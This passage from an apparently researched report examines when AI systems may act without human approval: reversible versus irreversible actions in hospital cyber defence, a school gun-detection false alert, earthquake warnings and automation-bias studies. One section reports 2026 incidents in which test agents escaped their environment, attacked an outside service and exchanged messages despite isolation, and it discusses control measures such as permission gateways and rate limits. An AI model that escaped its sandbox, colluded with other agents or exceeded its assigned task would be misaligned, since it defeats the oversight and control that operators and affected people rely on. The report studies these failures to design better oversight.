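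Such an update is useful against an attack because it quickly puts the same file on many computers, but that also spreads any fault in the file. Computers in thousands of unrelated organisations received it within minutes and failed together, so a hospital could not necessarily turn to a neighbour for help. Withdrawing the file did not repair the crashed machines. Many could not stay running long enough to receive a correction, so technicians had to fix them by hand. If a hospital has 4,000 such machines and 10 technicians who each need 10 minutes per machine, the repair takes about 67 hours of continuous work.

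CrowdStrike later committed to releasing such updates in stages, starting with a small group of computers. Staged release limits the damage from a faulty update but leaves the remaining computers without the new protection for longer. Automated response involves the same trade-off. A limit of 50 isolations an hour would reduce the damage from an agent's mistakes but would also slow a correct response to a fast attack. A hospital could set a higher limit for office laptops than for clinical machines, because wrongly isolating a laptop does less harm.

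The 2024 failure shows how one supplier's error can disrupt many organisations at once, but it came from ordinary software, so it can't be used to estimate how often an AI agent would err. In *SoK*, a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure from Australia's national science agency, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) warn that organisations relying on the same models and suppliers may share a hidden weakness. If twenty hospitals use the same agent, an update that makes it misread a routine backup as an attack could disconnect servers in all twenty on the same night.

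### What official advice permits

In a note of 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, describes AI agents as a potential "force multiplier for cyber defenders". It advises organisations to begin with lower-risk uses and give an agent more autonomy only as their confidence and safeguards mature. It also says that people should approve high-impact or sensitive actions, and that the organisation should be able to interrupt the agent and, where necessary, reverse its actions.

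*Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), is more specific. It recommends limiting autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible", and asks for human approval of "high impact or state-changing actions". Read literally, the two recommendations conflict, because isolating even one laptop changes its state. But the guidance also supports running several response playbooks at once at machine speed, with people overseeing the high-impact decisions. So ASD probably means to allow automatic isolation where the organisation has approved it beforehand and can undo it.

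Thapa and colleagues propose something similar under the name "bounded deployment", which combines restricted permissions, a way to roll back changes and human approval for some actions. The Cipher Brief's article also recommends treating reversible actions differently from irreversible ones, although it argues for more autonomy. People who disagree about how much to delegate can thus agree that reversible actions may be automatic and irreversible ones need approval.

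### Testing the line between reversible and irreversible

The principle is harder to apply than it appears, because an action can be reversible in software and irreversible in its effects.

| Action | How to undo it | What may remain afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a medication server | Reconnect it | Doses that nurses missed or gave twice |
| Disable a doctor's account | Enable it again | Harm from a delayed test or prescription |
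| Block data from a remote pumping station | Remove the block | An overflow that operators did not see |
| Shut down an emergency call service | Restart it | Calls that nobody answered |
| Restore a database from last night's copy | Possible only if someone saved the current version | Missing records from today |

Restoring an old copy, the action in the last row, can undo damage, but it also overwrites everything that staff have entered since the copy was made. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore lists data rollback among the changes that need human approval.

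As with a veto, isolating a server is reversible only if staff can restore the service before its absence does harm. Suppose an AI isolates a medication server by mistake, and a ward can work safely from printed medication lists for 60 minutes. If staff need 20 minutes to notice the isolation, 15 to establish that it was a mistake and 10 to reconnect the server, they finish with 15 minutes to spare. At night, when noticing takes 50 minutes, they finish 15 minutes too late, so the same action is irreversible. Printing the lists more often, or sending the ward an alarm when the server goes offline, could make it reversible at night too.

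The hospital also has to assess the combined effect of everything an agent could do in an hour. If an agent isolates 500 computers one at a time, each is easy to release, but the night technician may need until morning to release them all. An agent that disables the administrators' accounts could lock out the people who would reverse its other decisions, so the hospital has to keep at least one emergency account that the agent cannot control.

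Failing to act can also cause irreversible harm. Nobody can recall patient records once an intruder has copied them. If attackers are about to encrypt the medication server, waiting for approval may put it out of service for days, whereas isolating it by mistake might do so for an hour. A rule based only on whether the machine's action can be undone will favour waiting in both cases. The comparison used for the Dutch storm surge barrier avoids this bias because it includes harm from delay as well as from wrong actions.

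When both choices could hurt patients, a hospital can look for a narrower action, such as cutting the medication server's connections to office computers and the internet while keeping its links to the wards. This would stop many intruders while letting nurses keep using the server. Engineers have to design and test such a separation beforehand, because an agent cannot improvise it on a network where every machine connects to every other. For a small utility, this work may cost more than the agent, but it would also help a human responder and remain useful if the utility later abandoned the agent.

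### What the 2026 agent incidents imply

An agent with defensive powers might also act outside its task. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had first gone beyond their test environment, as ASD describes in its July note. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. In simulations run by the UK AI Security Institute, an unreleased OpenAI model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, according to a September 2026 article in The Next Web.

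A defensive agent needs some of the access that makes such behaviour dangerous. To isolate computers and disable accounts across a hospital, it must have authority over almost every computer and account, so telling it to stay within its task is not enough protection. In a safer design, the agent sends a request such as "isolate this computer" to a separate program, which holds the necessary passwords and checks the request against a list of permitted actions. This operating limit needs testing like any other safeguard, because the boundary around OpenAI's test also failed. ASD reports that the agents got out partly through a previously unknown flaw in other software.

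The incident also weakens the case for having agents supervise one another, as HelpAG's do. METR found that agents which were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Copies of the same model may make the same error or cooperate in it. A supervising agent built on a different model might do better, but a simple program that counts isolations and stops them at 50 doesn't depend on any model's judgment.

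The incidents do not show how often a defensive agent in a hospital would exceed its authority. OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity, and had given its agents a task that measured their ability to attack. The institute had also switched off protective filters. An agent with a defensive goal, normal safeguards and only two permitted commands would have less reason to leave its task and fewer ways to do so. A buyer should still ask which safeguards are active in the product, because a supplier may relax some so that the agent can analyse attacks.

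The institution also needs to know how long it would take to withdraw the agent's access. Columbus lists this "agent revocation time" among the possible replacements for breakout time. If an agent can isolate 50 computers a minute and staff need 12 minutes to revoke its access, it could isolate 600 after they decide to stop it. A separate limit of 50 an hour would keep the total to 50 in that hour, even if nobody revoked the agent's access.

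## Letting AI act on doors, alarms and lockdowns

Most large public buildings already have equipment that controls doors and lifts without anyone's approval. When someone sets off the fire alarm, the alarm panel typically releases the electric locks on escape routes and sends the lifts to an exit floor. It also cuts power to the magnets that hold corridor fire doors open, so the doors swing shut and slow the smoke. The panel follows fixed rules, and people put up with its false alarms because needlessly evacuating an office or a school usually means a few minutes waiting outside.

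An AI that analyses camera footage could operate the same doors, but it would mostly lock them, and locking a door by mistake can hurt people in ways that unlocking one by mistake usually doesn't.

### Fail-safe and fail-secure doors

Designers have to choose what an electric lock does when it loses power. A fail-safe lock unlocks, which suits an escape route, since a fire may cut the power just when people need the door. An electromagnet that holds a door shut is fail-safe because it has no pull without current. A fail-secure lock stays locked, which suits a drug storeroom or a server room, where a thief could otherwise get in by cutting the power.

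A fail-secure lock need not trap anyone. Many of these doors have a mechanical inside handle that always works, and the electronics control only entry. Doors are more difficult when electricity controls both entry and exit, as on some psychiatric, dementia and maternity wards, where staff have good reasons to stop certain people from leaving or being taken out.

During a lockdown, doors should lock and everyone should stay where they are so that an attacker can't reach them, but a fire alarm means everyone should leave. If both happen at once, the building needs a fixed order of priority, and either order can lead to deaths. If the fire alarm takes priority, an attacker can unlock doors by setting it off. In 1998, two boys in Jonesboro, Arkansas, used their school's fire alarm to draw pupils and teachers outside and then shot at them. If the lockdown takes priority, a false gun alert during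 a real fire could trap people in the smoke.

Fire codes generally favour escape, and doors that lock against entry but always open from the inside can remove much of the conflict between escape and lockdown. With these doors, the fire alarm doesn't have to unlock classrooms. People still have to know whether to stay or leave, and an AI could help without controlling anything by showing staff whether there is smoke or a gunman in the corridor.

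### How often a gun alert is true

Suppose a public building uses a camera system to look for guns and has 2,000 entries a day, or 5 million over 2,500 days. Only one of those entries is by an armed person. The system gives one false alert per 10,000 entries and detects 95% of weapons. These figures are invented and favorable to the system.

| Over 2,500 days | Number |
|---|---|
| Entries | 5,000,000 |
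| Armed entries | 1 |
| Expected true alerts (1 × 0.95) | 0.95 |
| Expected false alerts (5,000,000 ÷ 10,000) | 500 |
| Share of alerts that are true (0.95 ÷ 500.95) | About 0.2% |

The building gets a false alert about every five days, and only about one alert in 527 is real. A better detection rate would hardly raise that proportion, because even a system that never missed a gun would give 500 false alerts for every real one. Cutting false alerts by 90% would raise the proportion of real alerts to about 2%. For a buyer, the false alert rate therefore matters more here than the proportion of guns the system detects.

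Human review makes an approved alert more likely to be real, but not reliable. If reviewers reject 99% of the false alerts and accept 95% of the true ones, they pass on 5 false alerts and 0.9 true ones. Only about 15% of the alerts they approve are then real, so police who receive one should know that it is probably false.

Real systems also produce mostly false alerts. In Baltimore, 27 city high schools use walk-through scanners made by Evolv. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports that roughly 30% of the 14,000 entries each morning trigger an alert. That is about 4,200 alerts a day, nearly all for things like laptops and drink cans. School officials said the scanners had found no weapons in the previous school year and one BB gun in the current one. They suggested that the scanners deter pupils from bringing weapons. That may be true, but the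 scanners would also find almost nothing if pupils weren't bringing weapons in the first place.

A scanner alert normally leads to a bag check, so schools can tolerate thousands of them. They could not tolerate the same error rate if each alert locked the building. In the hypothetical building, a 20-minute lockdown after every false alert would add up to 167 hours for one armed visitor.

On these figures, the system can save the footage and send it to a reviewer by itself, since a mistake takes up only a minute of someone's attention. If the reviewer would catch every false alert, then by the comparison used for the Dutch barrier, a more serious automatic action is worthwhile only if acting at once on a true alert prevents more than about 526 times the harm caused by acting on a false one. That could be the case when lives are at stake. Keeping the front door locked for a minute while someone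 checks the picture might meet the test, but sending armed officers probably wouldn't, because a false alert could get someone killed.

### What happened at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County's school system, which is separate from the city's, uses Omnilert, a camera-based gun detection system. On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old pupil at Kenwood High School, was waiting outside with three friends after football practice. He was holding a bag of crisps, and Omnilert flagged him as possibly carrying a gun.

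The system had no authority to send police. Under the procedure described in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the district's safety staff review each alert and either validate it, in which case they notify the police, or cancel it. The update gives the results of a review by the schools and the county police, with this timeline:

| Time | Event |
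|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police department representative review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

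Many of the officers had drawn their guns. They made all four teenagers kneel, then cuffed and searched them, according to a lawsuit described in International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. They found no gun. The students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and several officials on 17 November 2026. No court has yet ruled on their allegations.

The district's review had worked, since three people rejected the alert within two minutes. The next step failed because cancelling the alert did not stop anyone else from acting on it. The official timeline and the complaint both place the cancellation before the call to police, although CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* places it after the search.

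Five people in the school system and ten in the police department had received the alert, according to The Baltimore Banner's account of an investigation by Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education. The district says it sends principals these notices only to keep them informed. But the principal had the image and could contact a police officer, which was enough to start an armed response without the reviewers.

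The principal opened the link in the text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Investigators found that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the cancellation text. The principal told them that she had tried to contact safety staff, and that she noticed the cancellation only after police told her they had cleared the grounds. The students' lawyer argues in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* that she overrode the cancellation. A court may have to decide which account is right, but the same weakness in the procedure made both possible.

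The warning also lost information as it was passed to police. It began as a machine's guess about an object, which reviewers had rejected, and reached the responding officers as a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. The inspector general found that the school system loses control over alert notifications once police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. The officers might still have caught the mistake. A lawyer for the students says the officers all had photos of the boy with the crisps, according to Kelleher's *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun*.

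Omnilert's own staff had earlier made the opposite decision. The company told CBS News that they saw an image that closely resembled a gun, verified it and forwarded it within seconds. According to the complaint, the software had given the alert a 90% confidence rating. A district that took this as a 90% chance of a gun would be badly misled. The Banner reports that fewer than 1% of the county's thousands of alerts since 2023 required a call to police.

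### Why the reviewers did not prevent it

Kenwood suggests that every route to an action must require approval. The district nominally used approval mode, but only the route through the safety office required approval. The case is weak evidence that human review is useless, since the reviewers got the answer right.

An alert sent to more people is less likely to go unanswered (the design of the approval function should cover what happens if it does), and a principal in the building may be able to move pupils away from a real gunman before anyone at head office has looked at the picture. But each extra recipient may also miss a cancellation. If each of 15 recipients has a 1 in 1,000 chance of acting on a cancelled alert, the 500 false alerts in the hypothetical building would lead to an average of seven or eight needless calls to police.

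The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, train staff and police twice a year, and have everyone use the Omnilert app instead of text messages. The app is the most important of these changes, because it would show everyone the alert in the same format. The investigators could not confirm that staff had received the original training, since the district provided no attendance records. Better training would help, but a principal would still have to remember the rule while looking at what seems to be a pupil with a gun. Software could put the word "cancelled" across the image itself, and a police dispatcher could phone the safety office before sending anyone. Omnilert now says that "a canceled alert must stay canceled", a sensible requirement for both the product and its users.

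It is still unclear what the software reacted to. A company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. The inspector general concluded that the perceived threat came from the position and angle of the boy's hand. If the people who investigate a false alert can't agree on its cause, the district can't easily tell whether the next software update has fixed the problem.

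Allen's family also suspects racial bias. The inspector general found none. The reasoning, according to The Banner, was that the software considers a moving object and not a person's race. But a model with no information about race can still make more mistakes about some groups, for instance if it handles darker skin worse in poor light. Comparing false-alert rates between groups would be a better test. Allen's grandfather also asks whether the principal would have called the police about white pupils, which nobody could find out by testing the software.

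### The case for a faster response

The strongest reason for automatic action is that a shooting leaves people almost no time to respond. In January 2025, a pupil at Antioch High School in Nashville fired 10 shots in 17 seconds, killing a 16-year-old before shooting himself, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026). Nobody could have reviewed an alert and ordered a lockdown in that time.

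In a press release, Omnilert argues that in most incidents, including those at Sandy Hook and Uvalde, the gunman was first visible on camera outside. If so, a camera could give the school time to lock its doors before he reached them. The company's software can trigger automated responses such as notifying police or locking doors, according to a summary of the Baltimore Sun's *Baltimore County Schools adds $2.66M technology purporting to detect guns using AI* (2023).

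But speed helps only if the system detects the gun. Antioch also used Omnilert, and the system was running that day, but it raised no alert because the gun was not visible to the cameras running the software. The 95% detection rate in the example above would therefore be generous, since it covers every armed person, including those whose guns the cameras can't see. Undark reports that there is little to no empirical evidence that AI systems have prevented shootings in places like schools.

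Kenwood also gives a rough idea of how much delay approval adds. Review took at most two minutes, while police took six minutes to arrive after the principal's report. Automatic dispatch would have saved up to two minutes in a real attack. On 20 October, it would have sent officers before the reviewers had finished, and the complaint's dispatch time of 7:21 implies that the first car needed only about two minutes to get there.

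### Earthquake early warning

An earthquake warning allows even less time for review, but automatic action is much easier to justify. An earthquake sends out fast, weak waves followed by slower, stronger ones that do most of the damage. Seismometers near the source detect the first waves, and computers estimate the earthquake's size and location, then send an alert that travels far faster than the shaking.

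The warning time depends on distance from the earthquake. If the damaging waves travel at 3.5 kilometres per second and the alert takes 8 seconds to produce and deliver, a town 100 kilometres away gets about 20 seconds. A town within 28 kilometres gets no warning, because the shaking arrives first. In Japan's magnitude 9 earthquake of March 2011, the public warning came more than 15 seconds before strong shaking in the north-east of the country.

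In that time, trains can brake, fire-station doors can open so that they don't jam with the engines inside, and valves can close to stop leaks. A train travelling at 120 kilometres per hour, with brakes that slow it by 4 kilometres per hour each second, can use 20 seconds' warning to slow to 40 kilometres per hour before the shaking starts. If a controller spends 10 of those seconds deciding, the train will still be travelling at 80.

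ShakeAlert, the earthquake warning system run by the US Geological Survey (USGS), can also be wrong. At 8:06 a.m. on 4 December 2025, it issued an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. People nearly 200 miles away in the San Francisco Bay Area received the alert, as Fang (2025) reports in *USGS says alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada*. ShakeAlert's operations lead told KQED that it was the system's first "through and through" false alert, though earlier alerts had sometimes reached more people than they should have.

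USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) gives a preliminary explanation. Software misread data from five seismometers as an earthquake. Three gave false readings because of faulty communications between Reno and the processing centres, a fourth had malfunctioned, and the fifth had picked up local noise in a city. The software's safeguards against such signals were insufficient.

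Requiring several stations to agree is a good safeguard only if they fail independently. Suppose each station has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false reading at a given moment. Five independent stations would all be wrong in one of every thousand trillion moments. If three of them share a link that fails as often as a single station, the chance is a million times higher. ShakeAlert has nearly 1,700 stations in California, Oregon and Washington, according to a news report on the website of the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, but the number of stations matters less than whether a shared fault can make them fail together.

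The error caused only modest recorded harm. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin as *USGS Earthquake Alert Inquiry 12.10.25* (2025), members of Congress wrote that it had confused emergency managers and the public. Fang reports that USGS cancelled the alert several minutes later, while FOX Weather's *USGS says Nevada magnitude 5.9 earthquake didn't happen* says the correction took roughly an hour. Either correction would have come too late to stop a train from braking, but the train could speed up again.

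### Which building actions can be automatic

| | Gun alert at a school | Earthquake warning |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false alarm | Armed police may confront children | Confusion, and delays where equipment responds |
| Time available | Seconds once shooting starts; perhaps minutes if a camera shows the gunman outside | Seconds to tens of seconds |
| Ease of reversal | Staff can recall police before they arrive, but cannot undo a confrontation | Operators can usually restart trains and reset doors |

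The two cases differ mainly in how a mistake affects people and whether anyone can correct it. Both can be over in seconds, so time alone does not distinguish them.

An AI system can reasonably operate doors, alarms or lockdowns without human approval if a person could not approve the action in time, if false alarms won't trigger it more often than the institution can tolerate, and if staff can undo it before it does harm. The action must also never stop people from escaping. Each action has to meet these conditions separately, so one alert may justify some automatic responses and not others.

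AI can reasonably be allowed to release escape doors in a fire. It can also be allowed to open a fire station's doors on an earthquake warning, because a false warning would at worst leave them open for a while. Valves need more care. Staff can quickly reopen a water valve, but after a gas valve closes, a technician may need to make the system safe again, and a hospital should not let a false warning cut off its oxygen.

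After a gun alert, a lockdown announcement needs a person's approval, because lockdowns for false alarms every five days would frighten pupils and soon teach them to ignore the signal. Sending armed police needs approval too. Whether the AI should lock the outer doors against entry is harder to decide. Everyone inside can still leave, and staff can quickly unlock the doors, but pupils could be shut outside with the gunman. A school might let the AI lock the doors where staff at the entrance can see who is outside and let them in.

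A second type of sensor could justify automating more of the response. Suppose the invented building also has a gunshot detector, which wrongly confirms one false camera alert in 10,000 and detects 95% of real shots. If the gunman fires, the two sensors would jointly produce about 0.9 true alarms and 0.05 false ones over the 2,500 days, so about 95% of joint alarms would be real. The building could then announce a lockdown without waiting for a person to approve it. The lockdown would come too late for the first person shot at, but it might protect people in other rooms. As with the seismometers, the calculation assumes that the two sensors fail independently, but a pupil letting off a firework in front of a camera could set off both.

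## What a person can do when asked to approve or supervise

In the invented hospital used to compare the costs of approval, a reviewer was worth having only if they caught more than 67.5% of the system's wrong actions. Few institutions know what share their own reviewers catch, and experiments on people who supervise machines suggest that at many institutions it would be lower than 67.5%.

### The work that automation leaves to people

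*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that automating an industrial process can add to the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Designers automate the routine work and leave the operator to handle abnormal conditions, which are the hardest part of the job. The operator also gets little practice, because the machine does the routine work. Someone who adjusts a pump by hand every day knows how it responds. After years of watching software adjust it, the same person may have lost some of that knowledge but still has to take over when the software fails, perhaps while also dealing with a burst pipe.

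A person's role depends on which tasks the machine takes over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed in 2000 that designers can automate four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. These correspond closely to the four parts of the time required (detect, diagnose, decide and act). In *What to Automate*, Taylor (2013) explains that the type of automation is the function being automated, and the level is how control is divided between person and machine. A hospital could fully automate detection, have software suggest a diagnosis, and leave the decision to a manager.

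MITRE, a US research organisation, summarises an earlier five-level scale by Endsley and Kiris. At the middle level, which is approval mode, the system decides and the person agrees. One level higher, the system acts and the person can only veto. On this scale, a person in approval mode is checking a decision the system has already made, and may never have looked at the evidence before seeing the system's interpretation of it.

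### What happened with earlier automation

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides automation bias into errors of omission and errors of commission. Missing an intruder on a server that raised no alarm is an error of omission, while disconnecting a healthy server because of wrong advice is an error of commission. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that studies of aviation and monitoring tasks found both kinds of error with non-AI automation.

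*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people understood the situation less well and performed worse when the automation failed. The harm was most likely once the automation moved from analysing information to selecting the action. This favours having software detect and diagnose an intrusion while the manager chooses the response.

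Passive monitoring also affects how well people take over when a machine fails. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment in which people benefited most when a machine carried out the task for them, as long as it worked. When it failed, they recovered less well if they had not been carrying out the task themselves. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human machine system performance* (2014) used a simulated weapons task in which the computer either found and identified the target but left firing to the pilot, or did everything. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task when they controlled the firing.

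An institution cannot apply the takeover times from such experiments to its own systems, because takeover time depends on how much the person has to find out. In the earlier example of a closed cooling valve, the servers overheated after 15 minutes and a technician needed 10 to correct the mistake. If the technician had been watching passively all night and needed 6 more minutes to work out what the system had been doing, the veto would take effect a minute too late.

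In *Response to Kaber*, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experimental data of this kind can predict how people will perform in complex work. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can predict from their parts. If they are right, a water utility would have to measure its own operators' catch rate, because it can't calculate that rate from the 18 experiments or assume that its operators would do better.

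### Recent experiments with AI advice

In one of the better recent tests, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), 167 security analysts each sorted 25 reported emails into malicious and harmless. Of these, 56 saw a Microsoft AI agent's verdict with a short reason, and a control group of 52 worked without it. The other 59 saw the emails in the AI's order of priority but did not know that an AI was involved.

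Bono gave each analyst in the first group two emails with deliberately wrong AI verdicts, a harmless email labeled malicious and a malicious one labeled harmless. He had warned the group that only about 80% of the AI's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "harmless" verdicts were correct.

When the AI called a threat harmless, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the threat, compared with 17% of the control group. This agrees with older findings on errors of omission. When the AI raised a false alarm, 54% of those who saw the verdict accepted it, but 48% of the control group also judged those emails malicious, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Analysts who saw the verdict therefore caught 46% of the false alarms, and without the AI's influence they would have caught only about 52%. Removing automation bias does not help much when the case is hard to judge even without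 the AI.

These rates are also imprecise because each analyst saw only one example of each error. With 56 people, a measured rate of 46% is compatible with a true rate from about 33% to 59%.

Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. He recommends that analysts skip the emails it labels harmless, because they mostly agree with its verdicts. This saves a great deal of time, but analysts who saw the agent's wrong verdict still caught 54% of the threats it had missed, and they would catch none of them if they skipped those emails.

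Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's programming agent, which asks permission to run commands on a computer. During each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

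Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. People caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, so adding human review would have raised the total to 943. The testers were not working on their own systems, though, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic used the study to support making the check the default in its own product, but it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

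Players of an online game about approving an AI agent's commands missed one threat in three over 40,000 plays, according to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. They presumably expected threats, unlike someone approving commands halfway through a day's work. Some commands were ambiguous because the players could not see how the computer was set up, and a real reviewer may have the same problem.

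| Test | Machine's error | Share that people caught |
|---|---|---|
| Bono, with the AI's verdict | Harmless email called malicious | 46% |
| Bono, with the AI's verdict | Malicious email called harmless | 54% |
| Anthropic, all sessions | Dangerous command | 13.6% |
| Anthropic, after 50 or more requests | Dangerous command | About 5% |
| scalex.dev, online game | Risky command | About 67% |

### Reviewers at their own workplace

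Experienced staff may do better on work they know. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, studied the security operations centre of a large university. Their AI agent gathered evidence about alerts and drafted reports but could not change anything on the network. Six analysts used it on 108 alerts between April and July 2026. They reused at least some of its text in 91% of cases but kept its verdict in 67%, and deleted its recommended action from 34 reports.

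The analysts often had information that the agent lacked. The agent was uncertain about 40 alerts, and the analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of those 26 involved a kind of connection that looks suspicious but that students at the university commonly set up, a fact that was not in any system the agent could search.

These figures show that analysts do more than approve whatever an AI writes, but they don't measure how often analysts catch its errors. Nobody independently checked who was right, and the analysts chose which alerts to give the agent. In seven cases the agent labelled an alert malicious and the analyst labelled it harmless, and the researchers judged only one of these to be a clear error by the agent. The analysts also never added an action that the agent had not recommended, so the study is weak evidence that they would notice an intrusion the agent had missed.

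Other research suggests that automation bias depends on the person and the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. The four that did not report it all used experts on tasks that suited their work. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the odds of following wrong AI advice on easy tasks were about 60% lower for participants from the US Military Academy at West Point than for the general public, after adjusting for differences such as age and trust in AI. The comparison cannot show whether military training made the difference or the academy attracts more careful people.

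The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work or when they viewed AI more favourably. The effect of time pressure is less clear, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) concludes that it may depend on the task.

To study its control rooms, an institution could borrow the experimental design of *Managing the unexpected* (2025). Researchers divided 92 people in a simulated formaldehyde plant into four groups with different kinds of support, one of which included AI advice. The participants' average age was 25, so a utility would want to repeat the exercise with its own operators.

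### What catch rate to assume

The earlier cost comparison can be repeated with Bono's figures. His assisted analysts caught 46% of false alarms and wrongly rejected 12% of the AI's correct malicious verdicts. This version assumes that the hospital's reviewers perform the same way, and it keeps the invented costs of 10,000 euros for waiting, a further 100,000 for rejecting a right action and 200,000 for a wrong action.

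| Share of alarms that are true | What the reviewer costs per alarm, in euros | What the reviewer saves per alarm, in euros |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 19,800 | 9,200 |
| 80% | 17,600 | 18,400 |
| 50% | 11,000 | 46,000 |

A reviewer who misses more than half of the false alarms is still well worth having if the system is often wrong, but does more harm than good on average if the system is usually right. The hospital should treat these results as a trial calculation, because judging an email differs from deciding whether to isolate a server.

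Until an institution has measured how many errors its own reviewers catch, it could assume they catch about 50% in occasional decisions that a qualified person has time to examine, and 5–15% in long runs of routine requests. These figures are rough judgments from a few studies. None of the experiments above supports a delegation that is acceptable only if reviewers catch 90% of errors.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

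Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, set out four conditions, developed by Sterz and colleagues, that a person must meet to oversee an AI effectively:

- **causal power**, the means to intervene;
- **epistemic access**, enough knowledge to recognise a risk and know how to reduce it;
- **self-control**, being in charge of one's own actions, which fatigue or alcohol can prevent;
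- **fitting intentions**, the motivation to do the job properly.

Suppose a technician is alone on a hospital's night shift. At 4 a.m., six hours into the shift, an AI agent asks for approval to isolate the medication server.

The technician can refuse the request, so they have some causal power. But they may need a manager's password to reconnect a server that the agent isolated earlier. In that case they can approve or refuse new actions but can't undo old ones.

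The technician's epistemic access, or ability to understand the situation, is worse. The screen shows a threat score of 92 and a list of failed logins, but not whether the wards have printed medication lists or whether a contractor is testing the server. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points out that a supervisor must have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. A better screen could supply the missing facts, but a tired technician might still overlook them.

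The technician's self-control is doubtful after six quiet hours. Gaube and colleagues write that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring because they cannot stay vigilant. This is a limit of human attention, so telling the technician to concentrate won't remove it.

Whether the technician intends to review requests carefully depends partly on the hospital. They may care about patients and still approve too readily if the hospital measures how fast staff close requests. They may also expect more blame for refusing an isolation that turns out to be needed than for approving one that wasn't. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for quickly accepting an AI's output.

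Under this account, oversight is ineffective if any one of the conditions is not met. The technician fails to meet at least one and probably three. A clearer display would improve only the second, so the hospital would also have to change the shift, the targets and the technician's authority.

### A better-supported supervisor: air traffic control

Gaube and colleagues use air traffic control as an example. AI tools predict traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, warn of possible collisions and recommend new flight paths. Controllers can accept, change or ignore a recommendation, and they or their supervisors can switch off a faulty tool.

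Controllers meet the four conditions much more easily than the hospital technician does. They can check the AI's prediction against radar and pilots' reports, so they have evidence that does not come from the AI. They direct aircraft throughout the shift, which keeps them involved and familiar with the traffic. If a sector becomes too busy, a supervisor can divide it between two controllers. Many organisations also have a basic backup system that lets every aircraft land if the main system fails.

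The example is a completed planning template, so it describes how oversight should work and gives no catch rate. Gaube and colleagues also list ways it could fail, including heavy workload and confusion over whether the controller or the supervisor is responsible. Still, it gives an idea of the staffing good supervision requires, and a hospital with one technician at night has no second person to take half the alerts.

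### How many reviewers the work needs

Suppose an agent proposes 60 actions an hour and each one takes three minutes to review properly. Reviewing them all would fully occupy three people. They would have no time for a difficult case, a phone call or a break, and any queue that formed in a busy spell might never clear.

A fourth reviewer adds some spare capacity. If requests arrive at random and review times vary widely, a standard queueing formula predicts that about half the requests will have to wait, with an average wait of about a minute and a half across all requests. Keeping four people on duty all week takes 672 hours, or about 18 full-time staff on 38-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and illness. This may cost a small utility more than the system itself.

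The institution most needs its reviewers in an emergency, which is also when requests multiply. If an attack raises the number of requests from 60 to 240 an hour, four reviewers can still handle only 80 between them.

| Time since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 40 | 30 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 80 | 1 hour |
| 1 hour | 160 | 2 hours |

Within a quarter of an hour, new requests would be waiting more than 29 minutes, which was CrowdStrike's average for how long an intruder took to reach a second system. If the attack ended after an hour and requests fell back to 60 an hour, the reviewers would need another eight hours to clear the queue.

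The reviewers could keep up with 240 requests by spending one minute on each instead of three. The institution's records would then show that a person had approved every action on time, but not that the reviewers had spent only a third of the time they needed on each one.

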